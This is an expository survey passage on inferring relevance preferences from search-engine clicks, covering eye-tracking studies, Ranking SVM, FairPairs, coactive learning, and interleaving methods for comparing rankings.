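The researchers then checked how often these preferences matched the judges'. Except in the first row, the figures below are percentages with 95% margins of error. The last row uses judgments of whole web pages instead of abstracts.

| | Click > Skip Above | Last Click > Skip Above | Click > Earlier Click | Click > Skip Previous | Click > No-Click Next | Agreement between judges |
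|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences per query | 1.37 | 1.18 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.68 | |
| First phase | 80.8 ± 3.6 | 83.1 ± 3.8 | 67.2 ± 12.3 | 82.3 ± 7.3 | 84.1 ± 4.9 | 89.5 |
| Second phase, normal | 88.0 ± 9.5 | 89.7 ± 9.8 | 75.0 ± 25.8 | 88.9 ± 24.1 | 75.6 ± 14.5 | |
| Second phase, reversed | 83.0 ± 6.7 | 84.6 ± 6.9 | 28.6 ± 27.5 | 79.5 ± 15.4 | 70.0 ± 15.7 | |
| Second phase, all | 83.1 ± 4.4 | 83.8 ± 4.6 | 46.9 ± 13.9 | 81.6 ± 9.5 | 70.4 ± 8.0 | 82.5 |
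| Web pages | 78.2 ± 5.6 | 80.9 ± 5.1 | 64.3 ± 15.4 | 80.7 ± 9.6 | 67.4 ± 8.2 | 86.4 |

In the first phase, "Click > Skip Above" agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. In the second phase, it agreed with the judges about as often as they agreed with each other. Its accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. The rule avoids much of the trust bias because it produces a preference only when a user skips a higher result and clicks a lower one. It also compares results only with others in the same list, so a poor list does not make its results look good.

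Using only the last click helped a little because, according to the 2007 article, the preferences this discards were only 67.1% accurate in the first phase. A last click may be better informed, since the user has seen more by then, and may also be the one that ended the search.

"Click > Skip Previous" was not clearly more reliable than "Click > Skip Above", even though the eye-tracking data showed that people most often read the abstract just above the one they click. In the first phase, the preferences from "Click > Skip Previous" were 82.3% accurate. The additional preferences that "Click > Skip Above" draws from results further up were 80.2% accurate, a difference well within chance.

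"Click > No-Click Next" has the highest score in the first phase, but Google's ordering accounts for much of that score. The rule always favours the higher of two neighbouring results, and Google's ordering is right more often than not. A user who blindly clicked the top result every time would score 62.4% under this rule. A user who blindly clicked the second result every time would score only 37.6% under "Click > Skip Above", so that rule's 80.8% is more impressive than it looks. The reversed condition is a fairer test of "Click > No-Click Next", because Google's ordering works against the rule. The rule scored 70.0% there, which is better than chance but probably worse than "Click > Skip Above".

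"Click > Earlier Click" assumes that people who have already found a good page will only click on something better. In the second phase, the rule did no better than chance, and in the reversed condition it was usually wrong. Joachims and colleagues suggest that people given a reversed list read so much before their first click that they can choose well straight away. If they start with the most promising abstract, their later clicks go to less promising ones. The rule did somewhat better when tested against judgments of the web pages, perhaps because people who open a disappointing page go back and choose another.

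### Limits of the evidence

The participants were young, educated and experienced searchers using one search engine. The second phase had only five people in each of the two manipulated conditions, and some margins of error exceed 25 percentage points. Even these margins may be too narrow because, as the 2007 article acknowledges, they are calculated as if every preference were independent, although one search can produce several.

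In *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics*, Sirotkin (2012) criticises the wide margins and a "worrying lack of result stability" between the two phases. The second criticism applies to some rules more than others. "Click > No-Click Next" fell by 14 points and "Click > Earlier Click" by 20, but the three rules based on skipped results hardly changed.

Sirotkin also points out that rules based on skipped results can only favour a lower result over a higher one. Reversing the list would therefore satisfy every preference the rules produce, which is a problem for an algorithm that learns from them alone.

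The accuracy figures leave out ties. A preference inferred from a click counts as right or wrong only if the judge preferred one of the two results, so a click that implies a preference between two equally good results is not counted as a mistake. The judges rated the top two abstracts as equal in about 40% of the second-phase searches described above.

Agreement with judges also doesn't show that a result was useful to the searcher. Searchers click based on abstracts, and most rules were about three points less accurate when the judges had read the pages. Sirotkin warns that researchers validate click measures against relevance judgments and relevance judgments against click measures, with little evidence that either reflects users' satisfaction. The 2005 study cannot provide that evidence, because its judges were not the people searching.

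*Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* reports that, outside the laboratory, clicks on Cornell's library search engine were spread over the ranks much as in the eye-tracking study. Agichtein, Brill and colleagues (2006) studied real-world web searches in *Learning User Interaction Models for Predicting Web Search Result Preferences*. They improved predictions of users' preferences by modelling how clicks for a given query deviate from the usual noisy pattern. According to the 2007 article, this line of work suggests that preferences inferred from many people's pooled clicks can be more accurate than those inferred from individual clicks.

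### Chains of queries

People often rephrase a query when the results disappoint them. In the second phase, students typed an average of 2.2 queries per question, and about 40% of queries received no clicks. The rules so far yield no information from a search without clicks, and they can never promote a page that was missing from the results. Joachims and colleagues therefore extended the rules to query chains, which are series of queries made with the same aim.

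If someone searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result, that result is probably a good answer to "oed" too, even if the page doesn't contain those letters. One of the new rules infers that the clicked result is better than the top two results of the earlier query, which got no clicks. This rule matched the judges' opinions of abstracts 84.2% of the time and of web pages 84.5% of the time, close to the 86.4% of the time that the judges agreed with each other on pages. It was accurate in all three conditions. Rejecting a whole page of results and searching again seems to be particularly strong evidence of preference.

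Other extensions worked less well. Preferring a clicked result to results skipped in an earlier query was 84.5% accurate in the normal condition but 54.6% in the reversed condition, about the same as guessing. The authors suspect that memory is the cause, since the earlier results are no longer on the screen when the user makes the later choice. Preferring a later click to a click in an earlier query matched judgments of abstracts no better than chance.

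The students also got better at writing queries. When the judges compared the top results of two queries in a chain and preferred one, they chose the later query's result 69.4% of the time.

In the study, the researchers knew which queries belonged together because they had set the questions. A search engine can only estimate this from signs such as shared words and the time between queries. This worked on Cornell's library search engine, but in 2007 it was still unclear whether it would work as well on the open web.

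### A replication in Germany

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the design with 25 German students in April 2016 (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). This time everyone saw prepared results pages for ten new tasks, and the students themselves rated how relevant the results were.

Students gave Google's top result about 80% of their first clicks when it was in its normal position, 55% when it was second and 50% when it was last, on a reversed page. In a statistical model, relevance had a much stronger influence on clicks than position did, while position had a stronger influence on what students looked at.

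The difference from the earlier work may mean people have become better at searching the web, as Schultheiß and colleagues suggest, but there are other explanations. Most of the students were studying library and information management or related subjects, and some may have taken courses on web search. They also rated the results after searching, so clicking a result may have led them to rate it more highly.

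### Current results pages

Both the original study and the German replication removed advertisements and showed a plain list of links. Google's pages now look quite different. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) recorded 47 people on 2,776 Google pages for shopping queries, and all but 26 of the pages had advertisements.

On such pages, people often look at things they have little intention of clicking. In *AllSERP*, Edmonds (2026) labelled the other elements in the same recordings. People looked at 99.7% of the advertising carousels at the top of the page, but only 10% of clicks were on them. They looked at 44% of the "People Also Ask" boxes, which list related questions, but clicked on one only twice in the whole dataset. A user may skip an element because it is an advertisement or because reading it was enough, and neither reason shows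 that the next link down is more relevant.

Since 2024, Google has also placed AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above many results. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked the eye movements of 36 people using simulated pages of this kind. People still read the links below the summary from top to bottom and clicked the higher ones more often. But they spent 59% of their looking time on the summary and only 9% on the first link. In an earlier study of pages with links alone, people spent 31% of their looking time on the first link. The two studies used different participants and page designs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

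Clicks have also become scarcer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. The comparison is observational. The researchers retrieved the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people originally saw. The gap remained after they controlled for the length and form of the query.

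PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks* reports on an experiment that hid AI Overviews from some users. Those users made more visits to websites, and engagement on the extra visits was just as high as on the others. The summaries therefore don't seem to remove only the careless clicks that an engineer could do without.

This weakens the most accurate of the query-chain rules. In the 2005 data, a search without a click followed by a new query usually meant that the results had failed. Today, someone might get an answer about a medicine from a summary, then search for its side effects and click a link. If the engine treats both queries as one chain, the rule will count the clicked page as better than the top two links for the first query, although the user may never have considered those links.

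Film and music services often replace the plain list with carousels, stacked rows of items that users scroll sideways. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed recordings of 87 people choosing films on 2,375 such screens. People mostly ignored the row headings and looked straight at the films, and their attention did not fall off from left to right as the web-search pattern predicts. When people had looked at a film, their chance of clicking it also varied with its position. This may be partly because each row listed films from most to least popular. "Click > Skip Above" has no obvious equivalent for carousels, because the films a viewer has passed over may be above the chosen one, to its left, or in a row the viewer never scrolled.

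## Training a ranking function on preferences from clicks

When users read a list from top to bottom, "Click > Skip Above" turns their clicks into pairs such as "page three over page two". These pairs cover only pages that users have already seen, for queries they have already typed. To rank other pages, a search engine needs a function that can score any page for any query. In 2002 Joachims introduced the Ranking SVM, which learns such a function from pairs. It adapts the support vector machine, a standard method for separating examples into two classes.

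### The Ranking SVM

The engine describes how well page $d$ matches query $q$ with a list of numbers called features, written $\Phi(q,d)$. The page's score is a weighted sum of its features, $w \cdot \Phi(q,d)$, and the engine sorts pages by score. Learning means choosing the weights $w$ so that the preferred page in each pair scores higher.

Clicks often contradict each other, so usually no weights satisfy every pair. Finding the weights that satisfy the most pairs is NP-hard, which rules out any known fast method for large logs. Joachims therefore gave each pair a slack $\xi_{ij}$ and solved an easier problem:

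$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot w + C \sum \xi_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \Phi(q,d_i) \geq w \cdot \Phi(q,d_j) + 1 - \xi_{ij}, \quad \xi_{ij} \geq 0 .$$

The preferred page $d_i$ has to score at least one point higher than the other page, and the slack makes up any shortfall. A pair in the wrong order needs a slack of more than 1, so the total slack is at least the number of misordered pairs. The term $\tfrac{1}{2} w \cdot w$ keeps the weights small. Without it, the one-point margin would have little effect, because doubling all the weights doubles every gap between scores. The constant $C$ sets how much the slack counts relative to the size of the weights.

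Each constraint depends only on the difference between the two pages' features, so existing software for support vector machines can solve the problem. The Ranking SVM's loss for each pair is $\max(0, 1-g)$, where $g$ is the preferred page's score minus the other page's. Changing only this loss, to $\ln(1+e^{-g})$, would fit a Bradley–Terry model in which the scores are the utilities.

Take the user who clicked results 1, 3 and 5, and suppose the engine has two features for each page.

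| Page | Title match (0 to 3) | Other engines that list it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

With weight $a$ on title match and $b$ on the other engines, the three pairs become:

- 3 over 2: $2a - b \geq 1$
- 5 over 2: $2a \geq 1$
- 5 over 4: $a + b \geq 1$

With $C = 1$, the best solution is $a = 2/3$ and $b = 1/3$, with no slack. Page 5 scores 3, page 3 scores 2.67, page 4 scores 2 and page 2 scores 1.67. The function ranks page 3 above page 4, although the clicks provided no direct comparison between them.

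Suppose the engine later shows page 5 above page 4, and a user taps page 4 by mistake. The new pair requires $-a - b \geq 1$, which contradicts $a + b \geq 1$. These two pairs need at least 2 points of slack in total whatever the weights, so they cancel out and the other pairs determine the solution, which moves to $a = 1/2$ and $b = 0$. Page 5 still scores higher than page 4, 1.5 to 1, because the remaining pairs favour pages with a better title match.

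### The first experiments

Joachims tested the algorithm on Striver, a search engine he built to merge the top 100 results from each of Google, MSNSearch, Excite, AltaVista and Hotbot. The ranking function used about 20,000 features, including a page's rank in each engine, the match between the query and the title, and the page's web domain. He trained the function on his own searches (112 queries in all), and it misordered about 10% of the pairs he had held back for testing. Google and MSNSearch misordered substantially more.

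About 20 researchers and students in artificial intelligence at the University of Dortmund then used Striver for three weeks, producing 260 training queries. Joachims compared the resulting function with each of three rivals by mixing the two rankings into one list and checking which ranking's results got more clicks, a method explained in the next section. The table gives numbers of queries.

| Rival | More clicks for the learned ranking | More clicks for the rival | Tie or no clicks |
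|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 46 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 22 |

All three wins are statistically significant at the 95% level. The win over Toprank is the most informative because Striver could draw on five engines and might have beaten Google simply by merging their results. Toprank merged results from the same five engines, but by a fixed rule that listed all their top results, then all their second results, and so on.

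The learned ranking function gave the most weight to the match between query and title (0.60) and to a place in Google's top ten (0.48). It also favored pages from CiteSeer, a search engine for scientific papers. That suits a group of computer scientists, so the experiment is stronger evidence for tailoring search to a small group than for improving the ranking for everyone. Joachims noted that a larger group supplies more clicks but its members want less similar things.

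### The list-reversal trap

Every pair from "Click > Skip Above" contradicts the displayed order, so reversing the list satisfies them all. If a page's original position is one of the features, a learner can reverse the list by giving high positions a negative weight. It would then fit the training data perfectly but produce a bad ranking. More clicks wouldn't help, because every new pair would also contradict the displayed order.

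This can happen even though most of the pairs are correct, because the rule leaves out evidence that the engine's order was right. When a user clicks the first result and leaves satisfied, for example, the rule extracts no pairs from that search.

In 2002, Joachims partly guarded against learning to reverse the list by adding 50 artificial pairs for every clicked page, each ranking it above a page drawn at random from the candidates. Clicked pages tend to be near the top and most candidates are much further down, so reversing the list would violate most of these pairs.

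Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, instead constrained the weights so that a learner could not reverse the list by giving position a negative weight. Their search engine, Osmot, covered the Cornell University library's website. It gave each page 28 features for its position in the original ranking, such as whether it was in the top 1, the top 2 or the top 100. They required each of these features to have a weight of at least 1. The original top page has all 28 features, so its position adds at least 28 to its score, while the position of the page at rank 100 might add only 1.

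Osmot also had a feature for every pair of a word and a page. When the query-chain rules favour a page that was missing from the results for a query such as "oed", the learner can raise the weight that links that word to the page. To reach first place, the page needs a word weight at least 28 points above that of the original top page. The optimization problem penalizes large weights, so this happens only when enough clicks support it.

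### Results with real and simulated users

Between June and December 2004, Osmot logged 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks. These gave 120,134 preference pairs, of which 45,610 did not depend on query chains. To find the chains, Radlinski and Joachims grouped queries that came from the same internet address within half an hour. In a sample they labelled by hand, this was right for 91.6% of pairs of queries. A trained classifier did slightly better, but they judged the gain too small to justify the extra computation.

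They then ran two live comparisons of about 1,200 queries each. In the first, users preferred the function trained on all the pairs on 32% of queries and the original ranking on 20%. In the second, they preferred the function trained on all the pairs on 17% of queries and a function trained without chains on 13%. Both differences are significant at the 99% level, though users showed no preference on many queries. The function trained without chains was never compared with the original ranking, so it is unclear from these results how much the pairs from single queries improve the ranking on their own.

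*Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* tested Osmot on simulated users. Each user reads down the list, clicks results that look relevant enough, and stops when their patience runs out. The researchers made the users worse at judging abstracts in four steps, so that 5%, 11%, 18% and finally 48% of the extracted pairs were wrong. The ranking improved at all four error rates, though by less at the higher ones, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds of training.

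A ranking function can be learned from pairs even when 48% of them are wrong, because random errors average out. If the errors are independent, about 2,500 observations of a pair are enough to separate 52% from 50% by two standard errors. Real users are probably much less noisy than this. Human judges in the eye-tracking study disagreed on about 14% of pairs, which suggests that a single judge is wrong 7% to 14% of the time.

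Making the simulated users trust high-ranked results more had no lasting effect on the rankings. Making them less patient did no significant harm in the early rounds, although the improvement levelled off sooner. These results are encouraging, but the simulation shares Osmot's main assumption, that people read from top to bottom, so it can't show what happens when they don't.

The minimum weights also leave the pairs as one-sided as before. Suppose two equally good pages sit next to each other halfway down the list. Users who click only the upper page produce no pair between the two, while users who skip it and click the lower one produce a pair against the upper page. The minimum weights delay the effect of these pairs, but after enough searches the learner will still swap the two pages for no good reason.

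### Random swaps

A more thorough remedy changes the list that users see. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, proposed an algorithm called FairPairs. It divides the results into neighbouring pairs, starting at random from the first or second result, and swaps each pair with 50% probability. No result moves by more than one place. When a user clicks the lower result in a pair, FairPairs counts the click as a vote for that result over the upper one.

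Each page now appears in the lower position some of the time, so votes can confirm the original order as well as contradict it. Suppose only half of users see the lower page. If 30% of those who see either page click it, each page gets clicks on 15% of the searches in which it is the lower one, and the vote is tied. If page A's rate is 40% instead, A wins by 20% to 15%. Position bias reduces both pages' clicks by the same proportion, so we don't need to know how strong it is to compare them.

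The general proof rests on two assumptions. Clicks must depend on how relevant the pages are and not on which pages they are, and a page's own relevance must affect its clicks more than the relevance of the page above it does. Write $P(r \mid s)$ for the chance of a click on a lower page of relevance $r$ when the page above it has relevance $s$. For a better page with relevance $r_i$ and a worse one with relevance $r_j$,

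$$P(r_i \mid r_j) - P(r_j \mid r_i) = \big[P(r_i \mid r_j) - P(r_j \mid r_j)\big] - \big[P(r_j \mid r_i) - P(r_j \mid r_j)\big].$$

The left bracket is the effect of improving the lower page, and the right bracket is the effect of improving the upper page. If improving the lower page has the larger effect, the better page wins the vote.

Radlinski and Joachims checked this on a search engine for about 350,000 articles in the arXiv archive of academic papers, using 44,399 queries and 48,976 clicks. They sometimes moved the fiftieth result into the top eight. When it appeared first or second, users clicked it on more than 5% of queries, compared with about 5% for the usual fifth result, so raw click rates made it look at least as good. The FairPairs votes correctly ranked it below the original top five. Users clicked the lower result in a pair slightly less when the upper one was poor, perhaps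 because some gave up, but the lower result's relevance affected clicks much more.

A learner that minimizes errors will find the perfect ranking if it can represent one and has enough votes on every pair of pages. The pairs from 2002 don't guarantee this and, according to the paper, tend to reverse any ranking. But FairPairs compares only neighbouring results, so the engine must occasionally insert distant results to learn about them. It also can't use query chains, and a page with a misleading title will still win votes.

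### Coactive learning

The FairPairs theorem covers what an engine will learn from enough data, but not the quality of the lists people see in the meantime. Coactive learning, Shivaswamy and Joachims's model in which users improve on what they are shown, has a guarantee about the quality of those lists. The guarantee depends directly on how much users improve the lists.

As before, $y_t$ is the ranking shown for query $x_t$ in round $t$, $\bar{y}_t$ is the better ranking inferred from the clicks, and $y_t^*$ is the best possible ranking. Feedback is called α-informative if the improvement from $y_t$ to $\bar{y}_t$ is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the improvement from $y_t$ to $y_t^*$, minus the slack $\xi_t$.

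*Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) describes the user as boundedly rational, meaning that she picks the best option among those she examines, which may be only a few.

The simplest algorithm, the preference perceptron, assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features, $U(x,y) = w_* \cdot \phi(x,y)$, with unknown weights $w_*$. It starts with all its own weights at zero. In each round it shows the ranking that scores highest under its current weights $w_t$, and then updates them:

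$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t).$$

Suppose an engine shows a single page and has to choose between pages 2 and 3 from the earlier table. With weights of 0 on title match and 1 on other engines, page 2 scores 3 and page 3 scores 2, so the engine shows page 2. If the user finds and chooses page 3 instead, the engine adds the difference in features, (2, −1), to its weights, which become (2, 0). Page 3 now scores 6 and page 2 scores 2.

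The goal is to keep the regret small, where regret is the average of $U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)$ over $T$ rounds. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the weights in round $t$, and assume every feature vector has length at most $R$. The proof has four steps.

1. The weights grow slowly. The engine showed the ranking that its own weights scored highest, so $w_t \cdot \delta_t \leq 0$. The squared length of the weights therefore increases by at most $\|\delta_t\|^2 \leq 4R^2$ per round, and after $T$ rounds their length is at most $2R\sqrt{T}$.
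2. The product $w_{T+1} \cdot w_*$ equals the sum of $U(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - U(x_t,y_t)$, which is the total improvement that users have supplied.
3. A product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths, so the total improvement is at most $2R\,\|w_*\|\sqrt{T}$.
4. Users supply at least $\alpha$ times the regret in each round, minus the slack. Dividing by $\alpha T$ gives

$$\text{average regret} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t + \frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} .$$

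Users can't keep making large improvements forever, because the weights would have to grow faster than the algorithm allows. If users always achieve a certain share of the possible improvement, then once their improvements become small, there can't be much left to improve.

If $R$ and $\|w_*\|$ are both 1, utilities lie between −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and no slack, the average regret is at most 0.04 after 10,000 rounds and 0.02 after 40,000. The engine doesn't need the value of $\alpha$, and the queries can be different every time. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general.

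### When users do not improve the list

The slack term does not have to shrink as more people use the engine. If it averages 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1/2, the bound never falls below 0.2. The 2015 article allows negative slack, so unusually helpful feedback in some rounds can make up for bad feedback in others. But when the list is already the best possible, any change makes it worse, so careless clicks on it always add positive slack.

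If users never look past the first result, their clicks leave the list unchanged and the engine doesn't update its weights. The slack then has to equal $\alpha$ times the missed improvement, and the bound reduces to the regret being no larger than itself. The guarantee also assumes a single set of true weights. If half the users want the basketball player and half the statistician, and the features don't distinguish the two groups, each group's clicks will undo the other's.

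To see whether real clicks improve a list, Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from the 16 students in the second phase of the eye-tracking study. For each chain of queries, they took the first list and moved every result the student had clicked during the chain to the top. They scored both lists using the judges' relevance ratings, giving higher positions more weight. The new list was better about 60% of the time and worse about 10% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the list hadn't changed because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The pattern held even for students who saw Google's results in reverse. This supports the assumption that users improve lists, but it doesn't measure $\alpha$, and it relies on the judges' ratings rather than a direct measure of what the students wanted.

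In simulations on search data from Yahoo!, the preference perceptron had lower regret over most of the run than a Ranking SVM retrained whenever the data grew by 10%. It also took 30 minutes instead of 20 hours.

Learning from clicks is harder in live search. Moving clicked results to the top can only push lower results up, so the list-reversal problem gradually returns as the ranking is updated. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) found that earlier coactive algorithms can be unstable and ineffective when clicks are noisy and biased. Like FairPairs, its new algorithm shows users slightly altered rankings. The algorithm has its own regret bound, and it substantially outperformed existing methods in a study on a live search engine.

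### Edits to a language model's drafts

A person who corrects a machine-written email produces an improved version, though not necessarily the best possible one. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) treat each edit as a preference for the edited text over the draft. Their algorithm, CoRLL, fits these preferences with a Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the language model to make the preferred text more likely.

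Language models are not weighted sums of features, so the original proof doesn't apply. The new bound keeps the slack term but replaces the other term with the total utility at stake in the pairs the learner misorders, divided by $\alpha T$. The regret still shrinks if that total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but nobody can guarantee this in advance for a neural network.

Tucker and colleagues tested CoRLL on models with up to 13 billion parameters, using a second language model in place of human editors. The trained models improved even when the editor rewrote only the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of a summary, and when about 40% of the preferences were wrong. On a summarization task, GPT-4 preferred the CoRLL-trained model's output to the untrained model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the usual method, which trains on choices between two of the model's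 own drafts. When the task was to give helpful answers, the figures were 59% and 54%.

The comparison favours CoRLL in one respect, because its training data included text written by the expert model, while the usual method learned only which of its own drafts the expert would prefer. The simulated editor also always edited towards the same goal that the researchers used to measure success. More recently, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several algorithms for learning from edits theoretically. How well any of these methods can work with real people depends on whether those people's edits improve the text.

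## Comparing two rankings by showing them mixed together

FairPairs swaps neighbouring results to find out which of two pages users prefer. Engineers more often need to know whether a new ranking function is better than the one already in use. They can test this with interleaving, which merges the two rankings into one list to see which ranking's results get more clicks. Joachims used this method to compare Striver with Google.

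With an ordinary click log, the engineer usually has to assume how strong position bias is. Interleaving avoids this by randomly choosing which ranking picks first in each search, so that each goes first half the time. Any extra clicks the top place attracts, whether from reading order or from trust in the engine, then go equally often to both rankings. The two rankings' results also share a page, so if poor results make users less choosy, this affects clicks on both rankings.

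The usual alternative is an A/B test, in which a company shows ranking A to one group of users and ranking B to another, then compares clicks or purchases per person. Some people buy something whatever they see and others never buy, so chance differences between the groups can hide a small improvement. With interleaving, the same person chooses between the two rankings' results while looking for the same thing. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* adds that A/B tests struggle because purchases are sparse and improvements tend to shrink as a search system matures.

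### Balanced interleaving

Suppose ranking A lists the pages a, b, c, d and ranking B lists b, e, a, f. In balanced interleaving, the engine tosses a coin once to decide which ranking goes first. It then goes down the two rankings in turn and skips any page it has already added. If A wins the toss, the list grows like this:

| Turn | Next page in that ranking | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | a |
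| B | b | a, b |
| A | b (already there) | a, b |
| B | e | a, b, e |
| A | c | a, b, e, c |

To assign credit, the engine takes the lowest result the user clicked and finds its position in whichever ranking places it higher. It then counts the clicked pages down to that position in each ranking. If the user clicks b and e, the lowest click is on e, which is second in B, so the engine counts clicks in the top two of each ranking. B's top two contain both clicked pages and A's contain only b, so B wins this search two to one. Each search counts as one win or a tie, however many clicks it contains, so a few very active clickers can't dominate the result.

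This rule can be unfair when the rankings are similar. Let A be (a, b, c, d) and B be (b, c, d, a), which only moves page a from the top to the bottom. The mixed list is a, b, c, d or b, a, c, d, depending on the toss. Suppose each user clicks one result at random. A click on a counts as a win for A, while a click on any other page counts as a win for B, because B lists b, c and d one place higher than A does. B therefore wins 75% of the searches, even though these users have no preference.

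### Team-draft interleaving

In 2008, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims proposed a method that avoids this problem. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, liken it to two captains choosing players for a friendly game. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranking goes first. The engine adds that ranking's highest page that isn't yet in the combined list, then does the same for the other ranking. It records which ranking supplied each page, and a click on the page counts only for that ranking.

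With the first pair of rankings, suppose A wins the first toss and B wins the second. The engine adds a for A and b for B, then e for B and c for A. The user sees the same list as before (a, b, e, c). If the user clicks on b and e, B now wins two to zero, because the click on b no longer counts for A as well.

When the two rankings are (a, b, c, d) and (b, c, d, a), each supplies two of the four pages, so random clicks favour neither. On the web, the two rankings may return slightly different copies of the same page. Radlinski and Craswell therefore had the engine skip any page very similar to one already in the list, so one good page couldn't fill two places.

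### A case that misleads both methods

Suppose 49% of the people who type a query want page a, another 49% want page b and 2% want page c. Ranking A lists a, b and x, and ranking B lists b, c and y. Nobody wants x or y, so A satisfies 98% of users and B only 51%.

Under either method, the mixed list contains all three useful pages. People who want page a click it, and A wins their searches. B wins the searches of people who want page b or page c. For page b, balanced interleaving credits B because B lists the page higher, and team-draft interleaving credits B because B always supplies it. B therefore wins 51% to 49%, even though it would leave almost half of the users without what they want.

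A gets no credit for having b in second place, because the mixed page always includes B's results too. After about 10,000 searches, the lead would be statistically significant. Interleaving rankings whose quality is already known would show how often real queries resemble this one.

### Tests on arXiv and Bing

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims did this in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008), using the search engine of the arXiv archive. They deliberately made its ranking function worse in two series of steps, so they knew in advance which function in each series should win. In one series, they ignored the structure of the articles' records and then also shuffled the top results. In the other, they swapped two, and then four, of the top results for lower ones.

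Researchers first tried eight absolute measures of how people used each version of the ranking function, including the number of clicks per query, how often people rephrased a query, how often they left without clicking and how long they took to click. None of the eight reliably tracked the quality of the ranking with the amount of data available. Even the unaltered function produced different figures in two months. It is also unclear whether a higher or lower figure should count as better, since a good list may attract more clicks because more results look useful, or fewer because the first click was enough. Both balanced and team-draft interleaving, however, identified the better functions accurately.

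These differences were large and artificial, whereas Radlinski and Craswell tested team-draft interleaving on five changes that a large commercial search engine had made during normal development. For each change, they collected 220,000 searches with at least one click. They ran every experiment from Tuesday to Friday so that weekend users wouldn't affect only some of the comparisons. For comparison, trained judges rated the top ten results for about 12,000 queries on a five-point scale.

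Three of the changes were major by the industry's standards, though they moved the usual quality scores by little more than half a point out of 100. The other two moved them by less than 0.2 points. Academic evaluations typically use 50 to 200 judged queries. When Radlinski and Craswell sampled that many, the better function scored higher on NDCG only 50% to 90% of the time. NDCG is a common score that gives more credit to relevant pages near the top. With about 1,000 queries, the result was consistent for four of the five changes, but the fifth was still uncertain with 10,000.

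Interleaving results generally matched the judges' ratings of which function was better. For very small differences, 50,000 interleaved searches were about as reliable as 5,000 judged queries. Judging the top ten results for 5,000 queries takes at least 50,000 ratings, so one user's search, which cost almost nothing, provided about as much evidence as one expert rating.

The judges' scores are not a perfect standard either. One of the minor changes greatly improved the results for a few rare queries. It scored higher than the old function on NDCG, but when the sample was large, the old function scored higher on another measure, the share of relevant pages in the top five. When two measures based on the same ratings disagree, a mismatch between interleaving and one of them doesn't show that the clicks were wrong.

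In 2012, Chapelle and colleagues identified the engine as Bing and analysed these experiments together with data from Yahoo and arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. This evidence is much broader than a test on arXiv alone, although all three services showed mostly plain lists of links at the time.

### Dueling bandits

A company with ten candidate functions could compare all 45 pairs, but that would show many users poor results. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009) look for a method that finds the best function while exposing as few people as possible to the others. In this field, a bandit is an option with an unknown payoff, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner tries one option at a time and sees its payoff, but in a dueling bandit problem it picks two and sees only which one wins, as in an interleaved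 search.

Write $\varepsilon(b,b')$ for the chance that function $b$ beats $b'$, minus one half. If $b$ wins 60% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. With $b^*$ for the best function and $b_1^{(t)}$ and $b_2^{(t)}$ for the two compared in search $t$, the strong regret over $T$ searches is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\varepsilon(b^*, b_1^{(t)}) + \varepsilon(b^*, b_2^{(t)})\right].$$

If the best function would beat the two being compared by 60% to 40% and 70% to 30%, that search adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to the regret. Weak regret counts only the smaller number, here 0.1. Both kinds of regret are zero once the engine settles on the best function and compares it with itself, which means showing only its results. Calculating regret this way requires the share of users who would have preferred the best function's results, but no measure of satisfaction.

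The algorithm, called Interleaved Filter, works in rounds:

1. Pick one function at random as the incumbent.
2. Compare the incumbent with each remaining function in turn, one search at a time, and keep a running win rate for each.
3. Drop any function that has lost to the incumbent often enough to rule out chance.
4. If a challenger beats the incumbent that convincingly, drop the incumbent and make the challenger the new one. Also drop every function that was behind the old incumbent at that moment, even if its losses could still be chance.
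5. Reset the win rates and repeat until one function is left, then use it for all remaining searches.

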